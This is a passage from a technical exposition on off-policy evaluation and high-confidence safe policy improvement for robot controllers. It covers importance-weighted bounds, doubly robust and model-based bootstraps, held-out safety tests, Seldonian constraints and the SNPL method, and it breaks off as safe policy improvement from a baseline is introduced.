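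If every trial returns 1, the true performance is 1 under any policy. Estimating it from weighted returns with a standard error of 0.1 still takes about 5,000 trials of 100 steps, or 33 billion trials of 500 steps. The required number of trials grows much faster with trial length when the policies differ more. If the evaluation policy chose its most likely action 90% of the time, the second moment would be 1.64 per step and almost 20,000 after 20 steps.

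Two common variants reduce the variance. *Per-decision* importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the weights of the actions up to that point, since later actions cannot have affected it. This does not help the cup arm, whose only reward comes at the end. *Weighted* importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trials. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but the estimate is biased when data are scarce. With a single trial, the weight cancels and the result is that trial's return, which estimates the behaviour policy's performance. As data accumulate, the estimate moves towards the evaluation policy's performance.

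Researchers also shorten the task. Hanna and colleagues held each action for four simulator steps in one of their tests. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) cut a simulated hopping robot's trials from 1,000 steps to 30 to avoid extremely large weights. Real robot tasks are often much longer than 30 steps. Trials averaged about 500 steps in the block-stacking tests in *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

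### Deterministic policies and continuous actions

Many robot policies are deterministic, so in each state they give one action all the probability. Suppose there are two possible actions at each step and the behaviour policy picks each with equal probability. Then only about one in a million recorded 20-step trials will match a deterministic evaluation policy at every step, and all the others will have an importance weight of zero.

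With continuous actions, such as motor torques, the probability of an exact match is zero, as Kallus and Zhou (2018) point out in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*. The evaluation policy might command a torque of 0.413 where the record has 0.412. They instead count actions that are close to the intended one and give more weight to the closest. Counting only very close actions reduces bias but leaves few usable trials and a high variance. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (2020) describes this smoothing as replacing the deterministic policy with a random one concentrated near it. A bound computed this way is therefore exact, at best, for a slightly noisy version of the robot's policy. Lee, Guntara and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*,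 learn from the data which differences between actions matter most, and they report much better accuracy than with other methods.

A designer could instead deploy a policy with deliberate noise, but the weights still grow quickly. Suppose both policies add normally distributed noise of the same size to a motor command, and their average commands differ by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The second moment of the weights is again 1.04 per step. If the average commands differ this much for every joint of a seven-joint arm, the second moment is 1.32 per step and more than 10¹² after 100 steps.

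Often the user cannot compute the weights. Deng and colleagues note that robot data sets rarely record action probabilities, because the data come from human operators, scripted controllers and earlier versions of a policy. The user can estimate the probabilities from the data, but then the guarantee also depends on how accurate the estimates are.

### Truncating the largest values

For random policies with known probabilities, the remaining problem is the huge range of the weighted returns, which loosens both Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound. Thomas and colleagues remove the dependence on this range in Theorem 1 of their paper. The argument below uses the same cut-off for all trials.

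1. Compute the weighted return Xᵢ of each of the n trials. These values are independent and never negative, and their average is at most ρ(πₑ).
2. Choose a cut-off c and replace every larger value with c, so that Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). This can only lower the average, so the average of Yᵢ is also at most ρ(πₑ).
3. Divide by c. The results lie between 0 and 1, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies to them.
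4. Multiply by c to return to the original scale.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

ρ(πₑ) ≥ Ȳ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the truncated values. The largest possible weighted return no longer appears. The theorem also allows different cut-offs for different trials, so the records may come from several behaviour policies, which Anderson's bound does not allow.

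A high cut-off c makes the last term large, while a low one discards too much of the return. The user must also choose c without looking at the trials used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one twentieth of the data, use its mean and variance to predict the bound for each possible c, and pick the c with the highest predicted bound. They then compute the actual bound from the rest of the data.

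They tested the bound on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Each trial had at most 20 decisions, and the evaluation policy was a modified version of the behaviour policy. The average weighted return over 100,000 trials was 0.191. The 95% lower bounds were as follows.

| Method | Lower bound on performance |
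|---|---|
| Truncated bound (Theorem 1) | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are useless, since performance cannot be below 0. Both correspond to a largest possible weighted return of about 1.5 × 10⁹. The paper gives this maximum as about 10^9.4, or 2.5 × 10⁹, but that would give bounds of about −216,000 and −9.7 million. The largest observed weighted return was about 316, and the best cut-off was around 100. At that cut-off, the last term of the truncated bound is only about 0.009.

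Even the lower bound of 0.154 required a lot of data. It is 0.037 below the sample average, and Hoeffding's inequality would give the same margin after about 1,100 trials of the evaluation policy itself. Off-policy evaluation makes sense here only if old trials are nearly free or new ones are dangerous.

The second test was a simulation of online advertising that Thomas and colleagues built with data from a large company's website. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per user, and the return was the number of clicks. The behaviour policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user and the evaluation policy 0.086. The 95% lower bound for the evaluation policy was 0.077 after 2 million trials, just enough to show an improvement, and 0.0803 after 5 million. They then ran the evaluation policy in the simulator for another million trials and combined all the data. A figure caption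 gives the resulting bound as 0.81, which must be a misprint for 0.081 because the true value is 0.086.

A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect 2 million trials in a couple of weeks or less, but a robot that takes a minute per trial would need almost four years without a break. The number of trials needed depends heavily on the policies and the form of weighting, though. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), reports an advertising example with different policies and a per-decision form of weighting, in which 100,000 trials were enough for a lower bound of 0.447% on the click rate, above the behaviour policy's observed 0.432%.

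### Using a model to reduce the variance

Importance weighting ignores anything the user could have predicted about a trial. *Doubly robust* estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses the weighted data only to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate from one trial is

v̂(s) + w · ( R − q̂(s, a) ),

where q̂(s, a) is the predicted return after action a in situation s, and v̂(s) is the average of these predictions over the actions the evaluation policy might choose. The weight now multiplies only the prediction error. For longer trials, the method makes such a correction at every step.

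In the earlier example where every trial returns 1, a model that always predicts 1 leaves no errors for the weights to multiply. Each trial then gives an estimate of exactly 1, whatever its length, whereas plain weighting has a variance of about 50 after 100 steps. If the model is wrong but the weights are correct, the model's errors cancel on average. The estimate is also accurate if the weights are wrong but the model is right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. However, a bad model can increase the variance.

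Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with the bootstrap. For each resample of the recorded trials, they estimate the evaluation policy's performance instead of taking a simple average. One version uses a weighted doubly robust estimate. The other, which uses no weights, fits a model of the robot's surroundings to each resample, runs the evaluation policy in the model, and averages the simulated returns. Both guarantees are approximate, as with any bootstrap.

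Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on mountain car, with a behaviour policy that acted at random, and on CliffWorld, a continuous task in which a point must steer around cliffs to reach a goal. On both tasks, their two methods generally needed fewer trials to come close to the true performance than bootstraps that used only importance weights. According to earlier results they cite, those bootstraps needed about a tenth of the data that exact bounds did. They repeated each experiment hundreds of times on mountain car and 100 times on CliffWorld to count how often a bound was too high. The error rates were around or below the permitted 5%, except with extremely little data, such as two trials.

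Hanna and colleagues also used CliffWorld to compare a linear model with a wrong one. The true dynamics are linear, so the linear model soon becomes accurate. The wrong model used squares and cubes of the position and velocity but not the values themselves. With this model, the purely model-based bound settled well below the true performance, and more data did not fix it. This error was on the safe side, but another wrong model could just as easily give a bound that is too high. The resamples would not reveal the problem, because they all use the same kind of model. The doubly robust version does not have this permanent bias, but with the wrong model it needed more data before it beat importance weighting alone.

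Hanna and colleagues showed that if returns lie between 0 and 1, the bias in the model's estimate is at most 2√2 · √K, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of trials in the model differs from the real one. A user could in principle subtract this limit from the bound, but keeping the correction below 0.05 would require a K of about 0.0003 for an entire trial, which is very hard to achieve for a robot that touches objects. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the limit is too loose to subtract and is better used to recognise tasks where a model will be unreliable.

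They recommend exact bounds with importance weights if a strict guarantee is essential and there are enough data. If the quality of the model is unknown, they prefer the doubly robust bootstrap. With few trials, this method is biased towards the behaviour policy's performance, so it is too optimistic when the new policy is worse. The error matters less if the only question is whether the new policy is better, because the bound will still tend to stay below the behaviour policy's performance. They recommend the model-based bootstrap when the evaluation policy is deterministic or the behaviour policy is unknown. Robots often meet one of these conditions, but their dynamics are complicated and hard to model.

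Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, tested similar methods on policies that were still learning. They used mountain car again, but had to estimate the behaviour policy's action probabilities. The bootstrap with weighted importance sampling never detected that a learned policy had become better than the behaviour policy. The model-based and doubly robust bootstraps did, and with one learning algorithm and 300 trials per round, they detected it in the fourth round of data. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this work for problems with few enough states and actions to list in a table.

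### Choosing the behaviour policy

If the user can still decide how to collect the data, running a policy other than the evaluation policy is sometimes better. Niekum describes work with Hanna, Thomas and Stone that searches for a behaviour policy whose weighted returns vary as little as possible.

Suppose the evaluation policy grasps the handle with probability 0.6, for a return of always 0.9, and the rim with probability 0.4, for a return of always 0.3. Its performance is 0.66. If the behaviour policy instead uses the handle with probability 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82, the weighted return is (0.6/0.82) × 0.9 = 0.66 for a handle trial and (0.4/0.18) × 0.3, also 0.66, for a rim trial, so one trial of either kind gives the exact answer. Such a policy exists whenever all returns are positive and actions have predictable results. But constructing it requires knowing the evaluation policy's performance,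 which is what the trials are meant to estimate.

The practical method starts with the evaluation policy and improves the behaviour policy step by step. It uses the gradient of the mean squared error with respect to the behaviour policy's parameters θ, which is

E[ −(w(τ) R(τ))² · Σ ∂ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) / ∂θ ].

The user can estimate this from trials without knowing the true performance. Each step reduces the error by raising the probability of actions from trials with large weighted returns. Niekum's charts show lower variance and better use of data than with ordinary trials of the evaluation policy, but he says the improvement is still not good enough.

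This method needs new trials, so it does not help a user who has only old records. It can also make the trials more dangerous. For example, if the user measures the drop rate by scoring a trial 1 when the crate falls and 0 otherwise, the search will favour policies that drop the crate more often, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on hardware.

### One random choice per trial

The weights grow with trial length because the policy makes a random choice at every step. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Iterative Stochastic Policy Optimization* (Kobilarov, 2015) instead draws the controller's settings at random once per trial and keeps them fixed. The controller itself can be deterministic with continuous actions. The weight does not depend on the number of steps, because it is a single ratio: the probability density of those settings under the new distribution divided by their density under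 the old one.

His algorithm runs a batch of trials, shifts the distribution towards settings with low costs, and repeats. Before each new batch, it uses earlier trials to compute an upper bound on the expected cost, or on the probability of a collision. With n trials from one earlier distribution and costs between 0 and b, the bound is

Ĵ + (α/2) · b² · e^D + ln(1/δ) / (αn).

Here Ĵ is an average of the weighted costs in which a logarithm shrinks the largest values, and α controls how strongly it does so. D is the Rényi divergence between the new and old distributions, and e^D is the second moment of the weight, which was 1.04 per step in the two-action example. Shrinking large costs makes a policy look safer than it is, so Kobilarov's upper bound needs the middle term as a correction. Thomas and colleagues can truncate large values without a correction because a lower bound on return stays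 valid when the estimate is reduced.

For the best α, the two added terms sum to b√(2e^D ln(1/δ)/n). With 1,000 trials, δ = 0.05 and b = 1, this sum is 0.077 if the distribution has not changed and 0.155 if the second moment of the weight is 4, so the bound stays useful after small updates.

Kobilarov first tried this on a simulated point robot that had to avoid obstacles. With the initial distribution, the robot collided in about 30% of trials. After repeated updates, the upper bound on the collision probability fell below 10%. He then simulated a four-rotor drone flying at an average of 20 metres per second through a cluttered environment with random gusts of wind. Each update used 200 trials, and the bounds used the five most recent batches. More than half of the first flights ended in a collision. The final collision rate was about 15% according to the text, but below 10% according to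 a figure caption. Kobilarov considered the bound on the collision probability too high to be practical, and suggested using more trials per update.

The guarantee covers only a controller whose settings the robot draws afresh from the new distribution for each trial, so it does not apply to one fixed controller drawn from that distribution. The proof also assumes that the user chose the distribution before seeing the trials, but the experiments used the same trials to choose the distribution and to compute the bound. A similar problem arises when someone tests several policies and keeps the best. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that nearly all the work it covers on off-policy intervals assumes a policy chosen in advance. An exact guarantee would need separate trials for the bound.

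### Recent work on robots

Recent methods rely more on learned models and synthetic data. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative model on half of the recorded trials and uses it to simulate the evaluation policy. It then uses the other half to correct the average simulated return, by comparing each reweighted real return with simulated returns from the same starting point. The halves are then swapped and the two results averaged. *PERRY* reports that its intervals consistently contained the true values in simulations of inventory control, medical treatment and robot control, and on real hospital records.

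This method's guarantee is approximate for any finite dataset because it holds exactly only in the limit of infinite data. Mandyam and colleagues cap the weights at about the square root of the number of trials, or 100 for 10,000 trials, to keep the intervals from becoming extremely wide. They acknowledge that their theory does not account for the resulting bias.

Deng and colleagues avoid importance weights by using *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a network to predict the probability that the task will succeed after a given action. At the last step of a recorded trial, the training target is the actual result. At earlier steps, the target is the network's own prediction for the next situation and the action the evaluation policy would choose there. The user needs no action probabilities, and the policy may be deterministic.

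Deng and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that stacked coloured blocks, using data from 150 human demonstrations and 100 trials of another policy. The three policies being evaluated had success rates of 33%, 58.5% and 81% in separate real trials, and the estimates were off by 7.5% of the true value on average. For the best policy, that would be about six percentage points. This is encouraging because the success labels came from a vision-language model that agreed with human labels only 83% of the time. However, these are point estimates with no lower confidence bound. Deng and colleagues could measure the error because they had also run the policies, but a user with an untested policy would not know whether the estimate's error was larger.

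Recorded data also have problems that the statistics do not correct. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) addresses recordings that stop before the robot finishes. These recordings look the same as failures, so performance estimates are too low. This error makes a lower bound more conservative, but it may lead a user to reject a good policy.

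Actions missing from the data are harder to deal with. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a policy requires data only along that policy's own path, which is less than a search for the best policy requires. But a new policy is often valuable because it does something the old one never did. If the cup arm has only ever used the handle, an exact bound gives a policy that uses the rim no credit for its rim trials, and a model-based estimate has to rely on guesses about how they would go. *Physical AI* concludes that off-policy evaluation can help choose between policies but cannot validate behaviour that the recorded data do not support. Measuring how well the rim grip works therefore requires trying it on the arm.

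## Searching for a policy and testing it on held-out data

The bounds so far assume that the user chose the policy before looking at the data. A learning algorithm compares many policies and keeps the one that looks best, which makes errors more likely. Suppose a workshop has twenty new policies for its cup arm, all with a true success rate below the required 0.9. The workshop runs separate trials for each policy and tests each one at δ = 0.05. If each policy has the full 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes and the workshop adopts a policy that isn't good enough is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

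Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*. If all twenty tests use the same recorded trials, they are no longer independent. The chance of a false pass is still 5% if the policies always pass or fail together, but it could reach 100% if no two policies ever pass on the same data.

A computer search may examine many thousands of policies. Thomas's dissertation describes the simplest approach, which uses all the data to find the policy with the highest lower bound and then compares that same bound with the threshold. In his preliminary experiments, this approach made far too many errors. He likens it to forming a scientific hypothesis from a data set and then testing it on the same data.

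### Correcting for many policies or testing only one

One remedy is to make each test stricter. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error probability by the number of policies, so the workshop would test each of its twenty policies at 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The error probabilities then add up to no more than 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent. Alternatively, the workshop can use part of the data to pick a single policy and the rest to test it at the full 0.05, since it runs only one test.

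To get the same margin from Hoeffding's inequality as a test of one policy chosen in advance, the correction needs twice as many trials with twenty policies, 3.3 times as many with 1,000, and 5.6 times as many with a million. Setting aside a fifth of the data for the search needs 1.25 times as many, however many policies the search considers. But a held-out test covers only the policy the search picked, which may be the wrong one. The correction uses all the data to compare the policies and tests every one of them, so it can be the better choice for a short list of ready-made policies.

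A search through continuous settings, such as the weights of a neural network, has infinitely many candidate policies, so the allowed error probability cannot be divided by their number. Dividing by the number of policies examined is not enough, because the search used the same data to find policies that score well on them. Thomas notes that scientists often have to test several hypotheses, for example to learn which symptoms a drug reduces. But a robot's owner needs only one good policy, so one test is enough.

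### The algorithm

The 2015 policy-improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses a held-out test and has four steps.

1. Put one fifth of the trials in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Search the training set for a single *candidate policy*, the one with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass the test.
3. Run the *safety test*, which computes the candidate's lower confidence bound from the test set alone.
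4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ−. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The test set is not used to choose the candidate, so the candidate can be treated as a policy fixed before the test. Its lower bound exceeds its true performance with probability at most δ. This holds for every possible training set, so it also holds when averaged over training sets. A candidate whose true performance is below the threshold can pass only if its bound is too high, so the algorithm returns such a policy with probability at most δ. The guarantee is exact with the truncated bound for weighted returns and approximate with Student's t or the bootstrap.

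This argument does not depend on the quality of the search. Step 2 could use any learning algorithm, or even pick a policy at random, and the error rate would still be at most δ. A poor search only makes the algorithm return "no solution found" more often.

That answer means only that the test data were not enough to show that the candidate is good. The user can collect new trials and test again, but should not split the old data again and retest. Testing on ten random splits of the same data amounts to running ten tests, and stopping at the first pass brings back the multiple comparisons problem.

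### Choosing a candidate that can pass

Searching only for the highest predicted performance often produces a policy that the test will reject. Suppose the workshop has 500 recorded trials, uses 100 for the search and 400 for the test, and sets the threshold at 0.85. The search finds two promising policies. The first has a predicted performance of 0.95, but it differs so much from the behaviour policy that its weighted returns have a standard deviation of 2. The second has a predicted performance of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

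With 400 test trials, Student's t would subtract 0.165 from the bold policy's average and 0.041 from the modest policy's. The predicted lower bounds are therefore 0.785 and 0.879, so only the modest policy is likely to pass. If the estimates are right and the averages are roughly normal, the modest policy will pass about seven times in eight and the bold policy about one time in four. A workshop that tests the bold policy will therefore probably not get a policy that passes.

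Thomas and colleagues therefore build the test into the search. For each policy, the algorithm uses the training set to estimate what the lower bound would be with as many trials as the test set contains. If this predicted bound reaches the threshold, the policy's score is its predicted performance. If not, its score is the predicted bound. The search therefore favours policies that are predicted to pass and, among those, the ones with the highest predicted performance. If it finds none, it selects the policy with the highest predicted bound.

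The predicted performance comes from weighted importance sampling. Its bias can lead to a worse candidate, but it doesn't affect the guarantee, because the safety test uses its own bound.

### Overfitting and mixed policies

The predictions are less reliable after a long search. With only 100 training trials, some policies will look excellent because they happen to favour the actions from a few lucky trials. The search tends to find these policies. Their predicted bounds are well above the threshold, but the policies fail on the test set.

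To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues limit how far the candidate can move from the initial policy π₀. They search only *mixed policies* of the form

μ(a|s) = α · π(a|s) + (1 − α) · π₀(a|s),

where π can be any policy and α is between 0 and 1. At each decision, the robot in effect follows π with probability α and the initial policy otherwise. If the cup arm now grips the handle half the time, a mixed policy with α = 0.2 grips it between 40% and 60% of the time.

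Mixing also keeps the importance weights small. In this example, if the initial policy collected the data, the weight for each decision stays between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second moment for 20 decisions is at most about 2.2. Without the limit, the search could choose a policy that always uses the same grip. The second moment would double with each decision and exceed a million after 20.

A small α rules out most of the lucky policies, but it also rules out large improvements. The algorithm chooses α by *cross-validation* within the training set. It divides the training trials into up to 20 parts, searches for a policy using all but one part, and scores that policy on the part it left out. It repeats this for each part and each value of α, keeps the α with the best average score, and runs a final search on the whole training set.

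Cross-validation takes a lot of computing time and does not always help. In a small grid task, Thomas found that cross-validation greatly improved results with the exact bound. With 50 trials, the algorithm changed the policy only when it used both the bootstrap and cross-validation. With 700 trials, cross-validation made the bootstrap version slightly worse, apparently because overfitting was no longer a problem and the limit on α excluded good policies.

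Another way to deal with overfitting is to make the search more pessimistic than the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that must be helpful while keeping the average harmfulness of their responses below a limit. The method widens the margin on the harm estimate during training, because repeated checks against the same training data make the search overconfident. The safety test then uses the ordinary margin. For the cup arm, doubling the margin in the search would lower the modest policy's predicted bound to 0.838. The search would then reject that policy and look for one with less variable weighted returns, which would be more likely to pass the test but might perform somewhat worse.

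### How to split the data

More training data helps the search find a good candidate and predict its bound accurately, but leaves fewer trials for the test. Under Hoeffding's inequality, giving one fifth of the data to the search makes the test's margin 12% wider than if the test used all the data. Giving the search half the data makes the margin 41% wider, and giving it three quarters doubles the margin.

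In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of splitting the data between search and testing, using a synthetic problem with 2,500 candidate policies and one decision per record. The algorithm returned a new policy in 51% of runs when a quarter of the data went to the search, 40% when half did, and 21% when three quarters did. The splits ranked the same with 1,000 and with 500 candidates.

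These results favour a large test set, as in the split of Thomas and colleagues, which leaves one-fifth of the data for the search. But the best split depends on the task. If good policies are rare and hard to recognise, the search needs more data. Thomas doesn't claim that his choices are the best, and says there were too many to optimise them all.

### Results on mountain car

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on mountain car. They set δ at 0.05 and used an estimate of the initial policy's performance as the threshold, so a new policy that passed was probably no worse than the initial one.

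With the exact bound, the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 trials, but it found improvements with 900. Adding cross-validation let it find improvements with 400. With 5,000 trials, the exact bound, Student's t and the bootstrap all led to an optimal policy. In an incremental version of the algorithm, which collects data in rounds, using the bootstrap led to improvements with as few as 50 trials. That is a single round on this task, so the algorithm searched for a policy with ten trials and tested it on the other forty.

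In the incremental experiments, fewer than 0.6% of mountain car policies were wrongly accepted with every type of bound, when up to 5% was allowed. There were no errors on the grid task or in a simulation of online advertising. The rates are low partly because the exact bound is cautious. They are also low because an error can occur only when the candidate is truly below the threshold, and a good search rarely selects such a candidate. A task where most promising-looking policies are bad would be a harder test.

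The advertising result is also weak evidence by itself, because its curves average only ten runs. By the Clopper–Pearson method, ten runs without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

### Improving the policy in rounds

Thomas and colleagues call the incremental version Daedalus. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the initial policy, and repeats the following steps.

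1. Run the accepted policy with the highest predicted performance for a fixed number of trials.
2. Add one fifth of the new trials to the training set and the rest to the test set.
3. Search for a candidate and run the safety test.
4. If the candidate passes and its predicted performance is higher than that of every accepted policy, add it to the list and empty the test set.

Collecting data in rounds is more efficient than collecting it all with the initial policy. Each accepted policy produces trials that resemble those that even better policies would produce, which keeps the importance weights smaller. With 200 mountain car trials and an approximate bound, Thomas and colleagues got an average return of about 0.6 from the one-off algorithm and between 0.7 and 0.86 from an incremental one.

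In each round, the probability of accepting a policy below the threshold is guaranteed to be at most δ. These probabilities can add up, so the probability of accepting at least one such policy over k rounds is at most min(1, kδ). The 2015 paper prints this limit as min(1, 2δ), which is correct only for two rounds. Thomas's dissertation from the same year gives min(1, kδ).

At δ = 0.05, the total error probability over ten rounds could be as high as 50%, and at twenty rounds the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. To keep the total at or below 5% over ten rounds, a user can run each test at δ = 0.005. Under Hoeffding's inequality, each test then needs about 1.8 times as many trials for the same margin. If the number of rounds is unknown, the user can test at δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, δ/8 in the third, and so on. The total then never exceeds δ, but later tests become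 very strict.

### Why old test data cause a problem

Daedalus discards its test data whenever it accepts a policy, which is wasteful when the data come from a robot. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend a variant, Daedalus2, which keeps the data. Its test set grows with each round, so its bounds become tighter. They used this version in their experiments.

Their proof does not cover this variant after the first change of policy. If the test set from the first round leads the algorithm to accept a new policy, that policy collects the trials for the second round, and the search uses some of those trials to choose the next candidate. The original test set has therefore influenced the second candidate, so the weighted returns from its trials may be biased estimates of that candidate's performance. This problem does not arise before the first policy change, because the initial policy collects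 all the data regardless of what the test set contains.

Thomas argues that the bias is small because the old test set affects later candidates mainly through a yes-or-no answer. A worst-case count supports him for the second round. Either the old policy or the new one collected the second batch of trials, and the error probability is at most 0.05 in each case, so it is at most 0.10 in total. But the number of possible histories can double with every round, so this limit soon becomes useless. Thomas expects the exact bound's conservatism to far outweigh the bias, and the low error rates on mountain car are consistent with that. But Daedalus2 has no exact guarantee after its first policy change, so a user who needs one must collect new test data.

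### Constraints other than return

The same search and test can enforce limits on other quantities besides return. The 2019 paper on preventing undesirable behaviour presented this as the *Seldonian framework*. The user writes one or more functions g₁, g₂ and so on, which measure undesirable behaviour, and gives each its own error probability. The convention is that gⱼ is zero or negative when the behaviour is acceptable. The algorithm a must then satisfy

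Pr( gⱼ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δⱼ for every j.

Returning "No solution found" counts as acceptable. For the cup arm, g₁ could be 0.9 minus the true success rate, and g₂ could be its rate of hitting the shelf minus 0.01. The candidate must pass a test for each constraint, so the algorithm can maximise something else, such as speed.

Adding constraints does not raise the risk of a bad result the way adding candidates does. A policy that hits the shelf too often still has to pass the shelf test, and its probability of passing is at most δ₂, however well it does on the other tests. But an acceptable policy can now fail any of several tests, so "no solution found" becomes more common.

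The 2019 paper applied the framework to diabetes treatment in simulation. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be dangerous within hours, while too little leaves blood sugar high, which does most of its harm over years. With a single reward, the designer has to decide how to weigh one against the other. A constraint lets a doctor limit low blood sugar directly. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment as a proof of concept in which the algorithm avoids policies that lead to dangerously low blood sugar.

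Zorzi and colleagues apply the framework to robots that must work with unfamiliar partners. Their example is a warehouse where a company controls one robot and other companies' software controls the rest. Some of the other robots slow down to avoid crashes, while others drive recklessly. The user supplies recorded trials, several ready-made policies and a list of ways the other robots might behave.

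The algorithm uses part of the data to estimate how the environment works and which type of behaviour each partner shows. It then uses these estimates in a doubly robust bound computed from the remaining data. It tests each of the ℓ policies at δ/ℓ, rather than choosing one candidate before the test, and selects the passing policy with the highest estimated return. With only about four policies, this correction loosens the bound only slightly.

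Zorzi and colleagues tested the method on three simulated games and compared it with a baseline that picked the policy with the highest estimated return and skipped the safety test.

- **Chain World** has three players who move forward only if they all choose the same action. The constraint required a minimum level of agreement, and δ was 0.15. The baseline chose an unacceptable policy in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the amount of data, while the new method never did. With Student's t, it returned a policy about a quarter of the time from only 20 recorded games.
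- **Blackjack**, in a version with two cooperating players, had a similar constraint and δ = 0.05. The method needed about 5,000 games before it began to return policies. With very little data, the version with Student's t occasionally returned a bad one.
- **Level-Based Foraging** has two players who must sometimes work together to collect food. Here the constraint was a minimum expected return. With 10,000 games and Student's t, the method returned an acceptable policy about 75% of the time, and it never returned a bad one.

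In the foraging game, the baseline stopped choosing bad policies once it had 5,000 games, because the constraint and the objective were the same quantity. In Blackjack, it often chose bad policies because a high return did not require the players to agree. More data cannot fix this if the algorithm selects policies by return alone. A separate test is therefore most valuable when the constraint conflicts with the objective.

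In the two larger games, Zorzi and colleagues also restricted the estimates to a plausible range to reduce their variance. Raising very low estimates to the bottom of the range can make a lower bound too high, so the results from these games are better read as evidence for an approximate guarantee. The method also assumes that partners do not change their behaviour in response to the new policy, but a cautious warehouse robot, for example, might well react to a faster neighbour.

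### Selecting and testing on the same data

Splitting the data works badly when differences between policies are small compared with the noise in the data. A policy that looks best on one part may look mediocre on the other and fail the test. Cho and colleagues developed *safe noisy policy learning* (SNPL) to use all the data for both selection and testing. It adds random noise to the selection so that the choice cannot depend too closely on any one record.

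SNPL first scans a fixed list of policies. For each one, it computes lower bounds for all the constraints from the whole data set, takes the smallest, and adds noise to it. If this noisy bound exceeds a noisy threshold, SNPL adds the policy to a shortlist, and it stops scanning when the shortlist is full. It then recomputes the bounds without noise, at a stricter error level and with a correction for the size of the shortlist. It returns the policy with the best estimated result among those that pass, or the baseline policy if none do.

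The noise makes the selection *stable*. Replacing any single record changes the probability of any particular shortlist by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε requires more noise. The definition comes from differential privacy, a field that uses noise to hide whether a person's data are in a data set. Because the shortlist reveals little about the records, testing on the same records is almost as good as testing on new ones. If the bounds would be wrong with probability α′ on new data, the probability of an error on the reused data is at most

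exp( nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/b)/2) ) · α′ + b,

where n is the number of records and b is any small positive number. Cho and colleagues set ε to 0.1/√n and the total error probability to 0.1. With b = 0.001, the exponential factor is about 1.22, so the bounds can use an α′ of about 0.081. Reusing the data therefore costs only about a fifth of the permitted error.

SNPL was tested on records from a large technology company that wanted to decide which users should receive text messages. The new policy had to keep at least as many users as the baseline without raising message costs by more than 50%. A full Bonferroni correction has to account for all 2,949 candidate policies, while SNPL only has to account for a shortlist of ten. In the exact version of the bound, the shorter list roughly halves the data needed for the same margin of spread.

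With 12,000 records and exact bounds, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs. The alternatives, three different splits and the Bonferroni correction, each did so in at most 34%. SNPL's average improvement was 150% larger than the best alternative's, and none of the policies it returned broke a constraint. With approximate bounds and at most 500 records, up to 44% of the policies that splitting returned broke a constraint. This happened when three quarters of the data went to the search, leaving at most 125 records for the test.

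SNPL did much worse on the synthetic problem, where the differences between policies were large compared with the noise. With 2,500 candidates, it returned a new policy in 20% of runs, compared with 51% for the best split and 54% for the Bonferroni correction. With 500 candidates, SNPL returned one in 19% of runs and the Bonferroni correction in 63%. In such cases, the noise SNPL adds hides good policies that the other methods find easily. Even on the company's data, with 4,000 records and approximate bounds, the Bonferroni correction achieved a larger average improvement than SNPL.

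The main obstacle to using SNPL on robots is the length of a trial. Each text-message record contains one decision, made with a known probability of one half, so a single record can change a bound only slightly, and the noise can be small. In a robot trial, the weights of many decisions multiply, so a single trial can change the bound enormously. Noise large enough to hide that change would also hide any real difference between the policies. SNPL also needs a fixed, finite list of policies, whereas a robot's search usually adjusts continuous settings. Unless the trials are very short, the held-out test is more practical.

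## Restricting the search to stay near a known acceptable policy

A designer can allow only changes that the data already support, instead of holding data back for a test. If every policy the search can reach is acceptable with high probability, the algorithm does not need a final test. The search starts from a *baseline policy* that the robot's owner already accepts, and the robot keeps to that policy wherever there is little data.

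### Improving on a baseline from old records

In *safe policy improvement*, the algorithm receives the baseline π_b and a set of recorded trials, and must return a policy π that satisfies

Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The threshold is now the baseline's performance minus a small allowed loss, ζ, so the user does not need to know how well the baseline performs. The baseline always satisfies this condition, so the algorithm can return it where it would otherwise report "no solution found".

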